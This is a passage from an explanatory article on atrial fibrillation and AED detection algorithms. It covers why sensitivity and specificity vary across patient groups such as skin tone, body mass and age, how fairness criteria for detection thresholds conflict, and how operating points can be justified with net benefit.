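Supporters of consumer screening argue that its value goes beyond preventing strokes with anticoagulants. Svennberg and colleagues, writing for the AF-SCREEN collaboration, note that a diagnosis can also prompt people to drink less alcohol, lose weight or treat high blood pressure, which may slow the disease. Doctors can also try to restore a normal rhythm early, which reduced strokes by about a third in people with recently diagnosed AF in the EAST-AFNET 4 trial. Svennberg and colleagues add that older people are becoming more comfortable with digital devices, so the mismatch between people who wear watches and people at risk should shrink.

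The Huawei study offers some evidence that alerts can lead to care. Of the 227 people with confirmed AF, 216 joined a treatment programme run through an app, and about 80% of those at high risk of stroke received anticoagulants. But the study had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether this care prevented strokes. EAST-AFNET 4 doesn't settle the question either, because its patients already had a diagnosis and watches may find milder AF. Svennberg and colleagues write that "robust evidence is lacking for recent-onset AF".

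Making false alerts easier to resolve would strengthen the case for a lower alert threshold, even without any new treatment. Stump and colleagues describe an online clinic in Basel where specialists read ECGs that people upload from their watches. One user's watch had labelled a recording as AF, but the specialist saw a normal rhythm with a single early beat, so the user didn't need further tests. If most false alerts ended this way, each would do less harm and a lower threshold would be justified.

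This works best if the person records an ECG while the pulse is still irregular. The Fitbit software in the 2022 study ran on a server after the device had sent its data, so it could not alert people in real time, and the AF might have ended before the alert arrived.

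## Why do sensitivity and specificity change from one patient group to another?

Sensitivity and specificity change from one patient group to another because some cases are easier to classify than others, and each group has its own mixture of easy and hard cases. A common textbook rule wrongly treats both rates as properties of the test itself, unlike PPV, which changes with prevalence. *An ontological analysis of medical Bayesian indicators of performance* traces this idea to Ledley and Lusted, early writers on statistical diagnosis, who thought the two rates depended on the disease and not on the population.

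### An average over the patients tested

A detector's overall sensitivity is a weighted average of its sensitivities in different kinds of patient:

Overall sensitivity = sum over all groups of (group's share of the arrhythmia cases × sensitivity in that group)

Specificity is the same kind of average over the people without the arrhythmia. If the mix of patients changes, so does the average, even if the software and its threshold stay the same.

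Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, credit Ransohoff and Feinstein with first describing, in 1978, how studies with too narrow a range of patients can misrepresent a test's performance in practice. Many writers call this "spectrum bias", but Usher-Smith and colleagues prefer "spectrum effect" because the variation in test performance is real and not just a flaw in the studies. They give the example of a pregnancy test, which would look better in an antenatal clinic than in the wider community. Almost everyone at the clinic is either clearly pregnant or accompanying someone who is, whereas the community includes women in the first weeks of pregnancy.

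In another of their examples, a family doctor finds two studies of the same test for bacterial infection. The first compared 40 infected hospital patients with 60 people from an orthopaedic clinic and found that sensitivity and specificity were both 97%. The second tested the general population and found a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%. If 10% of the doctor's patients have a bacterial infection, the PPV is 78% using the first study's results and 50% using the second's. Correcting for prevalence is therefore not enough if sensitivity and specificity were measured in patients unlike the doctor's own.

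Prevalence and the mix of patients often change together, so sensitivity and specificity can seem to depend on prevalence. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a review of 23 meta-analyses that found a significant link between prevalence and sensitivity or specificity in about a third of them. Specificity fell by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points for each percentage-point rise in prevalence. Their simulation suggests one reason. Many diseases are defined by a cut-off on a continuous scale, such as blood glucose, and a test misclassifies mostly the people close to the cut-off. Where the disease is common, more of the people without it are close to the cut-off, which lowers specificity, and more of the people with it are well past the cut-off, which raises sensitivity.

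AF is less a matter of degree, since a given stretch of ECG usually shows it or doesn't. An AF detector's error rates can still differ between groups for at least three reasons: the sensor may receive a weaker signal, the normal rhythm may be different, and the patients may have other conditions that resemble AF.

### A weaker signal

Melanin absorbs some of the light that PPG uses, so in people with darker skin, less of that light carries information about the pulse. Fat and thicker skin also scatter light, and simulations suggest that obesity can weaken the pulse signal by up to 40%.

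Sollee, Cheema and colleagues (2025), in *Fibricheck detection capabilities for atrial fibrillation (FDA–AF)*, tested whether this affects FibriCheck, an app that detects AF through a phone's camera. They analysed data from 236 cardiology patients at five hospitals in Belgium and the United States. Each patient placed a finger on the cameras of ten phones for a minute each, with up to three attempts per phone if the signal was too noisy. At least two heart rhythm specialists read 12-lead ECGs recorded during the same session and found AF in 60 patients.

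The main analysis covered 2,195 recordings. The software had a sensitivity of 96.3% and a specificity of 99.3%, and its accuracy did not differ significantly between the phones. A technician also reviewed every recording without seeing the software's classification or any details about the patient. The technician's classification replaced the software's wherever they disagreed.

| Group | Sensitivity, software alone | Sensitivity, after technician's check |
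|---|---|---|
| All patients | 96.3% | 99.0% |
| Pale skin (types I and II) | 97.6% | 99.3% |
| Medium skin (types III and IV) | 100% | 100% |
| Dark skin (types V and VI) | 79.6% | 93.8% |
| Body mass index below 30 | 98.2% | 99.1% |
| Body mass index of 30 or more | 93.7% | 98.8% |

The skin types come from the Fitzpatrick scale, which classifies skin by its response to ultraviolet light. Body mass index is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres, and 30 is the usual cut-off for obesity.

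The published percentages imply that the software missed 10 of 49 AF recordings from people with dark skin (a sensitivity of 79.6%) and 11 of 524 from everyone else (97.9%). People with dark skin contributed only 9% of the AF recordings, so their result hardly affected the overall sensitivity. If they had contributed half, the overall sensitivity would have been about 89% (0.5 × 79.6% + 0.5 × 97.9%).

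The mix of skin tones may also explain why sensitivity was lower in the American patients (95.1%) than in the Belgian ones (98.0%). Of the 158 Americans, 31 had dark skin, compared with one of the 78 Belgians. If all 49 AF recordings from people with dark skin came from Americans, the sensitivity in the other Americans was 97.9%, almost the same as in Belgium. This would also help explain why FibriCheck detected AF in all 30 patients who had it in the earlier Belgian comparison of four devices.

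However, the 79.6% is based on 49 AF recordings that probably came from just five people, since each patient gave up to ten. Sollee and colleagues expected half of their participants to have AF, but only a quarter did. The published 95% interval, 65.7% to 89.8%, was calculated as if the recordings were independent, but recordings made minutes apart from the same finger probably are not.

How much wider the interval should be depends on how the ten misses were spread among the five people. If each person had two, the published interval would be about right. If all ten came from one person, the software in effect detected the arrhythmia in four people out of five, and the interval would run from 28% to 99.5%. If recordings from the same person had a correlation of 0.5, the 49 recordings would be equivalent to about nine independent ones, and the interval would be roughly 40% to 97%. In the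 last two cases, the data would be compatible with no difference between skin types.

The study also cannot separate the effect of skin tone from that of body mass. The software missed 21 AF recordings. Fifteen came from people with a body mass index of 30 or more and 10 from people with dark skin, so at least four came from people in both groups. Sensitivity was also low (89.9%) in people with a previous stroke, which has no obvious optical explanation and may be due to the same few people.

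The technician's check raised sensitivity in people with dark skin, and their specificity stayed at 99.6%. The signals therefore seem to have contained enough information to recognise most of the AF, and the software did not use all of it. But across all patients, false alarms rose from about 11 to 21. The check can also take up to 48 hours, and most consumer products don't offer one.

Evidence from other optical sensors suggests that skin tone matters, although the size of the effect varies. *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* examined five finger clips that estimate blood oxygen. With darker skin, all five missed low oxygen more often and gave fewer false alarms. In one comparison, the miss rate was between 5 and 35 percentage points higher for a typical person with dark skin than for one with light skin. A stricter threshold would also produce more misses and fewer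 false alarms, so part of the problem was a shift in the readings. But the area under the ROC curve also tended to fall with darker skin, and changing the threshold cannot correct that.

For wrist heart rate monitors, the difference between skin tones seems to appear mostly during movement. In *Validity of heart rate measurements in wrist-based monitors across skin tones*, a study of 25 people, the average error at rest was 2.3 beats a minute in people with light skin and 3.0 in people with dark skin. During hard exercise, the errors were 3.5 and 16.5. *Influence of skin pigmentation on the accuracy and data quality* found no link between pigment and the average error of Apple and Garmin watches, but it found more outlying readings in people with dark skin and, for the Apple watch, more missing data. Watches check for AF when the wearer is still, so the errors during exercise should matter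 little. Missing data would matter more, because a watch cannot detect an episode it does not record.

### A different normal rhythm

Children's hearts beat faster than adults', so a heart rate that would be alarming in an adult can be harmless in a child. This matters for AEDs because their makers developed the algorithms on adult recordings.

In a book chapter on AEDs for children, Ruiz de Gauna, Ruiz and colleagues report average heart rates from more than 1,900 recordings. In a normal rhythm, the average was 74 beats a minute in adults, 102 in children aged 1 to 8 and 122 in infants. Supraventricular tachycardia (SVT), a fast rhythm that starts above the ventricles and that an AED should not shock, averaged 131 in adults and 187 in children. Ventricular tachycardia averaged more than 200 in both groups, so heart rate separates it from SVT well in adults but poorly in children.

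In *Comparative Analysis of the Parameters Affecting AED Specificity* (2006), Aramendi, Irusta and colleagues ran the algorithm of a commercial Spanish AED on recordings of rhythms that need no shock. The table shows how many it classified correctly. The percentages are calculated from the paper's counts and differ slightly from those printed in the paper.

| Rhythm | Adults | Children aged 0 to 14 | Children aged 1 to 8 |
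|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 187 of 187 | 359 of 359 | 278 of 278 |
| Other non-shockable | 255 of 256 (99.6%) | 150 of 191 (78.5%) | 62 of 85 (72.9%) |

The American Heart Association's goal for the second row is a specificity above 95%. The children's faster normal rhythms caused no errors, but 40 of the 41 errors in the full group of children were in SVT. This algorithm uses the heart rate to set thresholds for three measures of the waveform, and at high rates those thresholds make a shock more likely. The children's SVT averaged 201 beats a minute, a rate that in the adult recordings occurred only with shockable rhythms.

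Part of the drop in specificity comes from the mix of rhythms. SVT made up 76% of the children's abnormal non-shockable recordings and only 26% of the adults'. If the children's recordings had contained the adult share of SVT, specificity would have been about 91%, much closer to the goal but still below it.

Other adult algorithms have done better. Relias Media's *Accuracy of the Automatic External Defibrillator in Children* summarises a 2001 study by Cecchin and colleagues, who tested one on recordings from 191 children. The algorithm advised against a shock for every non-shockable rhythm, including SVT, and detected 96% of VF. Its sensitivity for rapid ventricular tachycardia was 71%, just below the goal of 75%. It used the stability and shape of the waveform as well as heart rate, so it depended less on rate. Aramendi and colleagues concluded that an algorithm for all ages should rely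 more on the shape of the waveform.

Another solution is to develop the algorithm on children's recordings. Atkins, Scott and colleagues (2008), in *Sensitivity and specificity of an automated external defibrillator algorithm*, did this with criteria written for children. On recordings from 198 children, the algorithm detected 96% of shockable rhythms and correctly classified 99% of 161 SVT recordings as non-shockable. Three of the eight authors worked for ZOLL, an AED manufacturer. According to ZOLL's *Pediatric Defibrillation*, some of its devices switch to a child algorithm when a rescuer attaches child-sized pads.

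Results from real emergencies differ again, because most children in cardiac arrest do not have SVT. Menant, Lavignasse and colleagues (2025), in *Automated external defibrillator*, studied 349 people under 18 whom the Paris Fire Brigade treated for cardiac arrest between 2010 and 2018. The Schiller AEDs wrongly advised a shock in only 3 of 1,515 analyses of non-shockable rhythms, a specificity of 99.8%. Of those 1,515 rhythms, 985 were asystole, which the devices always classified correctly. The 99.8% is probably a better guide to the risk of a wrong shock than the Spanish algorithm's 78.5%, since rescuers attach AEDs mainly to children who have collapsed and have no pulse. But it is little help in predicting how the Schiller devices would handle a child who had fainted with very fast SVT.

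In the Paris study, the devices missed 9 of 85 shockable rhythms, a sensitivity of 89.4%. They detected 71 of 73 cases of VF with large waves, but only 3 of 6 with small waves and 2 of 6 cases of rapid ventricular tachycardia. Menant and colleagues list several possible reasons for the misses, including a tachycardia just under the algorithm's cut-off of 150 beats a minute and VF so fast that it resembled electrical noise from muscles. They excluded recordings with artefacts or a pacemaker, so the devices may do worse in everyday use.

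### Conditions that mimic the arrhythmia

A detector learns signs that usually accompany its target condition, but other conditions can produce the same signs. *Sensitivity is not an intrinsic property of a diagnostic test* notes that specificity therefore depends on which other illnesses people without the disease have.

A clear example is a digital stethoscope that screens for weakly pumping hearts, though not for arrhythmias. It records an ECG and heart sounds, and its software flags people whose left ventricle probably pumps out 40% or less of its blood with each beat. In *Automated Detection of Reduced Ejection Fraction Using an ECG-Enabled Digital Stethoscope*, Guo, Pressman and colleagues (2025) tested it on 2,960 adults who were due for a heart ultrasound.

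| Group | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | 77.5% | 78.3% |
| Permanent AF | 100% | 50.0% |
| Pacemaker | 87.3% | 41.1% |
| Left bundle branch block | 93.9% | 28.2% |

In left bundle branch block, the electrical impulse reaches the left ventricle late, which widens the spike on the ECG. The block was present in 18% of the patients with weak hearts and 4% of the others, so the software probably treats a wide spike as evidence of a weak heart. That raises sensitivity in patients with the block, but most patients who have the block and a normally pumping heart get a false alarm. A flag multiplies the odds of a weak heart by 3.6 in the whole group but by only 1.3 in patients with the block.

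The overall specificity depends on the mix of patients. In the published counts, among people without a weak heart, the software correctly left unflagged 86% of those with a narrow spike (1,716 of 1,993) and 48% of those with a wide one (247 of 513). The overall specificity was 78.3% because about one in five had a wide spike. In a clinic where half did, it would be about 67%. About a quarter of the false alarms came from people whose hearts pumped out 41% to 49% of their blood with each beat, just above the cut-off, where Usher-Smith and colleagues would expect errors.

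The main rhythms that detectors mistake for AF are extra early beats, as in Apple's test of its ECG app, and other irregular rhythms. The Withings watch reported AF in 24% of the patients with another arrhythmia but in none of those with a normal rhythm. At those rates, its specificity would be 98.8% in a population where 5% of people without AF had another arrhythmia, and 88% in a clinic where 50% did. AF can also be mistaken for another rhythm, as in the wrong AED shock that Hulleman and colleagues describe.

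It is harder to decide whether atrial flutter should count as AF. The atria beat fast but regularly, and the ventricles may beat regularly or irregularly, so the pulse may or may not look like AF. Doctors often treat flutter like AF because it also raises the risk of stroke, and the Finnish ECG network counted the two together. Sollee and colleagues left flutter out of their main analysis, which removed ten patients and 99 recordings.

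That choice could change FibriCheck's figures substantially. If flutter counted as a condition to detect, the software's sensitivity would range from 82% if it had flagged none of the 99 recordings to 97% if it had flagged all of them. If flutter counted as a mimic, flagging all 99 would lower the specificity from 99.3% to 93.6%. A person using the app at home may have flutter without knowing it, so figures that exclude flutter describe a slightly easier task than detection at home.

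### How a better detector can score worse

Differences in the mix of patients can even reverse a comparison between two detectors. Suppose two AF detectors, A and B, were tested in separate studies. Some of the AF cases were easy to detect, with a strong signal and long episodes, and others were hard.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy cases detected | 392 of 400 (98%) | 198 of 200 (99%) |
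| Hard cases detected | 40 of 50 (80%) | 170 of 200 (85%) |
| All cases detected | 432 of 450 (96%) | 368 of 400 (92%) |

Detector B is better at both kinds of case, but its overall sensitivity is four points lower because half of its cases were hard, compared with one in nine of detector A's. This reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, would lead a buyer who compared only overall sensitivity to choose the worse detector.

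The two detectors can be compared fairly by applying their results to the same mix of easy and hard cases. If half the cases were hard, detector A would have a sensitivity of 89% and detector B 92%. If one in nine were hard, A would have a sensitivity of 96% and B 97.4%. Detector B is more sensitive with both mixes, although the size of its lead depends on the mix. If A had been better at easy cases and B at hard ones, the mix would also determine which had the higher overall sensitivity.

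Published comparisons seldom make this adjustment. Sollee and colleagues compared FibriCheck's 96.3% sensitivity with those of other devices cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration, which ranged from 85% to 99%, and judged FibriCheck to be as good or better. But each figure came from a different group of patients. The 85% was for one version of the Study Watch, and a later clearance for the same watch listed 96.1%. The software may have improved, the later patients' arrhythmias may have been easier to detect, or both.

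To adjust for the mix of patients, each study must report its results separately for every group that matters, with enough people in each. For FibriCheck, one of the figures to adjust would be the sensitivity in people with dark skin, which was probably measured in five people.

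## Should every patient group have the same threshold?

If a detector misses more AF in one group of patients than in another, its maker could give each group its own threshold. Researchers disagree about whether that would be fair. Some want the same standard of risk for everyone, some want the same error rates in every group, and some want the threshold to depend on the harm each patient faces.

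### Three views of equal treatment

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, argue for a single threshold on the probability of the outcome. A designer should estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible, using age, sex or race if they improve the estimate, and then treat people at similar risk alike. If the threshold is 20%, anyone with a 25% probability of AF should get a flag, whatever their group.

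Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, instead compare people with the same true state. Their criterion of equalised odds requires a detector to have the same sensitivity and the same specificity for AF in every group. A looser version, equal opportunity, requires only equal sensitivity. A designer can meet either criterion after training by setting a separate threshold for each group, sometimes flagging only a random share of people with a given score. Hardt and colleagues argue that this moves the burden of poor prediction from the disadvantaged group to the decision maker, who then has a reason to collect better data. According to *The ethics of data mining in healthcare*, these two criteria are the most common definitions of fairness in clinical prediction.

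Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction*, judge a model by the health benefit it brings each group, minus the harm of false alarms. They allow different thresholds wherever treatment helps one group more than another. Bench's AF thresholds, which are lower for people at higher risk of stroke, follow the same reasoning. This is compatible with a single standard of risk, because Corbett-Davies and Goel assume that errors harm everyone equally and accept that unequal harm can justify different thresholds.

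The 2026 US guidelines on statins, which are cholesterol-lowering drugs, combine a shared threshold with an age-specific one. *Statin Recommendations among US Adults with the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guidelines* (2026) applies their main threshold, a 5% risk of heart attack or stroke, to everyone from 30 to 79. People aged 30 to 59 can also qualify through a 30-year risk of at least 10%, which accounts for the longer time a young person's disease has to develop.

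### Two groups under one threshold

Suppose an AF detector's probabilities are perfectly calibrated and its threshold is 20%, so a miss counts as four times as harmful as a false alarm. Among 1,000 older people, half have a 10% probability of AF and half have a 50% probability. Among 1,000 younger people, 800 have a 5% probability and 200 have a 30% probability. The detector flags the 500 older people with a 50% probability and the 200 younger people with a 30% probability.

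| | Older group | Younger group |
|---|---|---|
| People with AF | 300 | 100 |
| Correct flags | 250 | 60 |
| False alarms | 250 | 140 |
| Sensitivity | 83% | 60% |
| Specificity | 64% | 84% |
| PPV | 50% | 30% |

The rates differ even though the same rule applies to everyone. Most AF in the older group occurs in people with a high probability, whereas 40 of the 100 younger people with AF come from the large group with a 5% probability.

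To reach 83% sensitivity in the younger group, the detector would have to flag 467 of the 800 people at 5% risk, chosen at random because their scores are identical. That would find 23 more cases but add 443 false alarms, or 19 for each case, although a miss is only four times as harmful as a false alarm. The alternative, lowering the older group's sensitivity to 60%, would leave 140 people with a 50% risk of AF unflagged. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues object to equalised odds because in practice it often achieves equality by "levelling down" the better-served group.

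The next table gives the total harm of each rule, counting a false alarm as 1 and a miss as 4. The figures are rounded.

| Rule | Older group | Younger group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold of 20% | 450 | 300 | 750 |
| Sensitivity of 83% in both | 450 | 650 | 1,100 |
| Sensitivity of 60% in both | 660 | 300 | 960 |
| Sensitivity of 66% and specificity of 72% in both | 606 | 391 | 996 |

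The last row shows the least harmful way to satisfy equalised odds with this detector. It flags 121 younger people at 5% risk and does not flag 104 older people at 50% risk, so both groups are worse off than with a single threshold.

Setting each group's threshold by how harmful a miss is compared with a false alarm can widen the gap in error rates further. If a miss were 12 times as harmful as a false alarm in the older group, because of their higher risk of stroke, their threshold would be 7.7% and the detector would flag all of them. The detector would then add nothing, and doctors should offer everyone in the group an ECG. If a miss were only twice as harmful in the younger group, their threshold would be 33% and the detector would flag nobody.

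### What the theorems assume

Two mathematical results show that some definitions of fairness conflict. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, rearranges the two-by-two table into this formula:

False-alarm rate = [prevalence ÷ (1 − prevalence)] × [(1 − PPV) ÷ PPV] × sensitivity

If two groups have different prevalence but the same PPV, and that PPV is below 100%, they cannot have both the same sensitivity and the same false-alarm rate. This is true for any detector at any threshold, whether or not the scores are calibrated.

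The formula explains a dispute over COMPAS, a score US courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk rating. The developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was about equally likely to be correct for both groups. Both findings were accurate. In the data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so even with equal PPV and sensitivity, the false-alarm rate would be 1.6 times as high for black defendants as for white ones.

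Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, consider the scores themselves, before anyone sets a threshold. They define three conditions:

- The scores are calibrated within each group.
- People who have the condition get the same average score in each group.
- People who do not have the condition get the same average score in each group.

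They prove that all three can hold only if prediction is perfect or the groups have the same prevalence. A version of the theorem covers approximate fairness, and the result applies to a doctor's estimates as well as to software. In the AF example, people with AF have an average score of 43% in the older group and 20% in the younger, while people without AF average 24% and 9%. If prevalence is equal, the three conditions are compatible, but a useful detector may still not meet them. Giving everybody the average risk would then meet all three without helping to identify who has AF.

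Kleinberg and colleagues do not recommend which condition to give up, but Corbett-Davies and Goel do, using an argument known as inframarginality. A small change in a threshold affects decisions only for people close to it, so whether the threshold is in the right place depends on their risk. Sensitivity and specificity average over everyone, including people far from the threshold, so they depend heavily on how risk is spread within the group. A difference in error rates between groups is therefore weak evidence that the groups are treated unequally.

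The argument that a single threshold is best for every group needs more assumptions than the two theorems do. The risk estimates must be accurate, each kind of error must do the same harm to everyone, and there must be enough capacity to act on every flag. The decision about one person must also not affect the value of the decision about another. The assumption of equal harm clearly fails for AF because stroke risk varies so much.

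Limited capacity can also affect whether groups should have the same threshold. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues modelled lung cancer screening in which only 3% of people could have a scan. Setting thresholds to favour the most deprived fifth of the population reduced overall benefit by at most 0.8 units per 10,000 people and raised the benefit to that fifth by as much as 4.2 units. A health service could reasonably accept that trade-off.

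### When one threshold preserves a disadvantage

Suppose the younger group's sensor signal is so poor that the detector cannot distinguish people with a 5% chance of AF from those with a 30% chance, so it gives all 1,000 a score of 10%. The scores are perfectly calibrated, because 100 of the 1,000 have AF. But if both groups have a threshold of 20%, the detector flags nobody in the younger group and misses all 100 cases, so that group gets no benefit from it. A threshold below 10% would flag everyone in the group.

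Corbett-Davies and Goel give the example of a bank that judges loan applicants only by their neighbourhood. Its risk estimates can be calibrated even though it denies loans to creditworthy people in poor areas.

Now suppose the signal ranks people correctly, but the scores come out at half the true risk, so that 30% appears as 15% and 5% as 2.5%. A threshold of 20% again flags nobody, but this time doubling the scores, or using a threshold of 10% on the uncorrected ones, restores the sensitivity of 60% and specificity of 84%. If the scores are left uncorrected, this group needs its own threshold to be held to the same standard of risk as other groups.

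Hardt and colleagues' argument about incentives is most persuasive where the detector gets a poor signal. If FibriCheck's lower sensitivity in people with dark skin is real, requiring equal sensitivity in every group would give the maker a reason to improve the software. Requiring equal false-alarm rates would do so less reliably, because a maker could comply by making the predictions worse. In the COMPAS data, Corbett-Davies and Goel could equalise the false-alarm rates by making the predictions for black defendants less accurate, which lowered the area under the ROC curve to 0.57.

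### Telling the causes apart

A tester can separate these causes by checking calibration within each group and drawing a separate ROC curve for each.

| Calibration in the group | ROC curve compared with other groups | Likely cause of the gap | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Similar | A different mix of risks | Keep the same risk threshold |
| Poor | Similar | Scores too high or too low | Recalibrate |
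| Good | Lower | A weaker signal or harder cases | Improve the sensor or data, or add a human check |
| Poor | Lower | Both problems | Recalibrate and improve the information |

Comparing error rates alone can also mislead in the other direction. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, analyse six ways in which groups can differ. Equal error rates follow automatically in only one of them, where the disease looks the same in both groups and differs only in prevalence, and the model ignores group membership. An AF detector that ignores age might come close to this and have the same sensitivity and specificity in young and old people. But the same score would then mean a much lower probability of AF in a young person, so a single threshold would apply two standards of risk. Pfohl and colleagues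 conclude that equal performance is an unreliable measure of fairness. Neher and Wolfson (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance*, focus on calibration within groups because many of the other criteria conflict.

Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, tested 117 models that detect findings on chest X-rays, in two hospitals that record patients' race. Within each hospital, no model's area under the ROC curve differed significantly between race groups. But the false-alarm rate differed significantly in 107 models at one hospital, typically by 12 false alarms per 100 X-rays without the finding, and in 54 models at the other, typically by 6. The pattern persisted when the researchers trained models on race-balanced data.

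Lotfinia and colleagues suggest examining the threshold for each group before retraining a model. Similar ROC curves are a sign that the model ranks patients about equally well in each group, but they do not show that the thresholds should differ. If a given score means the same risk in every group, the gap in sensitivity and specificity between groups comes from a different mix of risks, and separate thresholds would treat patients at equal risk differently.

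*A Vision Transformer for ECG-Based Detection of Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction* used a single threshold, 0.45 on its network's raw scores, to detect weakly pumping hearts in patients of all ages.

| Age | Patients | Share with a weak heart | Sensitivity | Specificity | Area under the ROC curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 60 | 1,349 | 8.2% | 80.0% | 89.3% | 0.918 |
| 60 to 75 | 1,465 | 8.7% | 77.3% | 81.0% | 0.863 |
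| Over 75 | 1,278 | 9.3% | 86.6% | 72.3% | 0.850 |

The network flagged about a third of the patients over 75 and a sixth of those under 60, although weak hearts were almost equally common in both groups, so prevalence explains little of the difference. The smaller area under the curve for the older group suggests that their ECGs are harder to classify, and the developers point out that ageing changes the ECG in ways that resemble a weak heart. Each group had fewer than 120 patients with weak hearts, so the gap in area is only somewhat larger than chance would usually produce.

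Sensitivity was highest in the oldest group, which a lower ROC curve alone does not explain. The network generally gives older people higher scores, which moves them to a different operating point. Those scores may be correct, if more older patients are at moderate risk, or they may overstate the risk. The developers checked calibration only for all patients together, so it is unclear from the published figures which is true. If the scores are too high, recalibrating by age would raise specificity and lower sensitivity in patients over 75.

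*RISED* (2026), a framework for testing medical AI before use, sets limits for such checks. The area under the curve may differ by at most 0.05 between the best and worst groups, and the network's gap of 0.068 between age groups exceeds that. The average calibration error may be at most 10 percentage points in each group, which is too loose for a rare condition. A model that predicted zero risk of a weak heart for every patient would pass, because fewer than 10% of patients have one.

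Calibration within groups can look good even when the data are wrong. *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models* (Chakradeo, Huynh and colleagues, 2025) describes an American algorithm that chose patients for extra care by predicting their healthcare costs. Black patients had less access to care and so cost less than equally ill white patients, and the algorithm rated them as healthier. A similar error could arise for AF if doctors missed it more often in one group and testers used medical records as the reference standard. Pfohl and colleagues also warn that a biased selection of people can invalidate these checks unless the tester knows how the selection worked. The Apple and Fitbit studies selected people in this way, since only those who had received an alert wore a patch.

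### Remedies and their price

Recalibration is the cheapest remedy, but it needs enough cases from each group and cannot raise a group's ROC curve.

Adding missing information can do more. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues built a model of diabetes risk from the records of 477,558 people in the UK. Without ethnicity as an input, the model underestimated risk in Asian and Black people, and Asian people got less than half the benefit they got when ethnicity was included. Including ethnicity also narrowed the health gap between the white and Asian groups.

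Some researchers have tried to close gaps between patient groups through training. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic-Aware Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection Pretraining for Equitable Rare Cardiac Diagnosis*, first used over a million ECGs to train a network to fill in hidden stretches of a recording and predict the patient's age and sex. They then trained it to diagnose heart conditions, and report consistent accuracy across age and sex groups.

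A model with a smaller accuracy gap between patient groups can still be less accurate for every group. Patel, An and Chen (2026), in *Are ECG Foundation Models Always Better?*, compared networks that predict heart failure from an ECG. They measured how often a network gave the higher score to whichever of two patients developed heart failure first. The largest difference between racial groups was 0.050 for an ordinary network and 0.028 for one pretrained on 1.5 million ECGs. But the ordinary network was more accurate in all three groups, and its overall accuracy was 0.800, compared with 0.791 for the pretrained network.

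Developers can also train a model to have equal error rates across patient groups. *Creating Fair Models of Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Disease Risk* (2018) shows that this is feasible for predicting heart attacks and strokes, but involves trade-offs. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) summarises a later comparison by Pfohl and others, who found that constraining training in this way typically did not increase net benefit. They recommended training the model normally and adjusting the thresholds afterwards.

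When a group's signal is poor, a detector can also return no result or send the recording to a person. The technician's check in the FibriCheck study caught most of the AF that the software had missed in people with dark skin. Returning no result avoids false reassurance, but if the weak signals come mostly from one group, that group gets fewer results. Testers should report the share of unreadable recordings for each group.

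### Thresholds set by race

Doctors already use age to estimate stroke risk, so an AF threshold that varies with age raises few objections. Using race is more contentious, partly because race often stands in for income, insurance or access to care. Chakradeo and colleagues describe a calculator, introduced in 2007, that estimated a woman's chance of a successful vaginal birth after a caesarean. It predicted a lower chance for African American and Hispanic women, which steered more of them towards another caesarean. Social conditions probably explained the difference in past outcomes, and the calculator carried that difference into future care. Its developers removed race in 2021.

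Ignoring race can also do harm, as the diabetes model shows. Chakradeo and colleagues cite American research that found breast screening would have to start ten years earlier for Black women than for white women to detect cancer at similar rates. Starting everyone at the same age can therefore mean screening the two groups at different levels of risk.

US law adds another difficulty. As Corbett-Davies and Goel described it in 2018, the Constitution's equal protection clause makes it suspect for a government body to use race explicitly unless doing so serves a compelling public interest. They gave race-conscious university admissions as an example of a permitted use, but the Supreme Court rejected it in 2023. Under a separate standard, disparate impact, a practice can be unlawful because of its unjustified effect on a protected group, even if it never refers to race. Federal law applies that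 standard only in certain fields, such as employment and housing. Neither rule determines what a private device maker may do, but a public hospital that set alarm thresholds by race would have to justify it.

For arrhythmia detectors, signal strength is usually a better basis for adjustment than race. Skin tone varies widely within every racial group, and an optical sensor can measure the strength of its own signal. When the signal is weak, a watch could prompt the wearer for another reading or switch to its ECG, without recording anyone's race. In a comparable radiology study cited by Lotfinia and colleagues, Lotter reduced a racial gap in missed diagnoses by setting separate thresholds for different X-ray views.

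## How should an operating point be justified and reported?

The best operating point depends on *r*, the net harm of a miss divided by the net harm of a false alarm, and people disagree about *r*. Van Calster and colleagues asked clinicians from several countries how likely cancer must be before a woman with an ovarian tumour should have advanced surgery. Their answers ranged from 5% to 40%, which correspond to *r* values from 19 down to 1.5. Patients, cardiologists and insurers may differ as widely about AF. A device maker can't settle this disagreement by quoting one value of *r*, but it can show the values for which its threshold beats the alternatives.

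### Net benefit

Vickers and Elkin proposed a measure for this purpose in 2006:

Net benefit = TP ÷ n − (FP ÷ n) × [pt ÷ (1 − pt)]

TP is the number of correct flags, FP the number of false alarms and n the number of people tested. The threshold probability, pt, is the break-even probability 1 ÷ (1 + *r*), so the term in brackets equals 1 ÷ *r*. When *r* is 4, four false alarms cancel one correct flag. The formula has no separate term for misses because the benefit of a correct flag is the harm of the miss it prevents.

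The table shows net benefit per 1,000 people at the invented AF detector's two operating points, calculated with the formula at a prevalence of 10%.

| | pt = 20% (*r* = 4) | pt = 2% (*r* = 49) |
|---|---|---|
| Original threshold (90 correct flags, 45 false alarms) | 78.8 | 89.1 |
| Lower threshold (97 correct flags, 180 false alarms) | 52.0 | 93.3 |
| Flag everyone (100 correct flags, 900 false alarms) | −125.0 | 81.6 |
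| Flag nobody | 0 | 0 |

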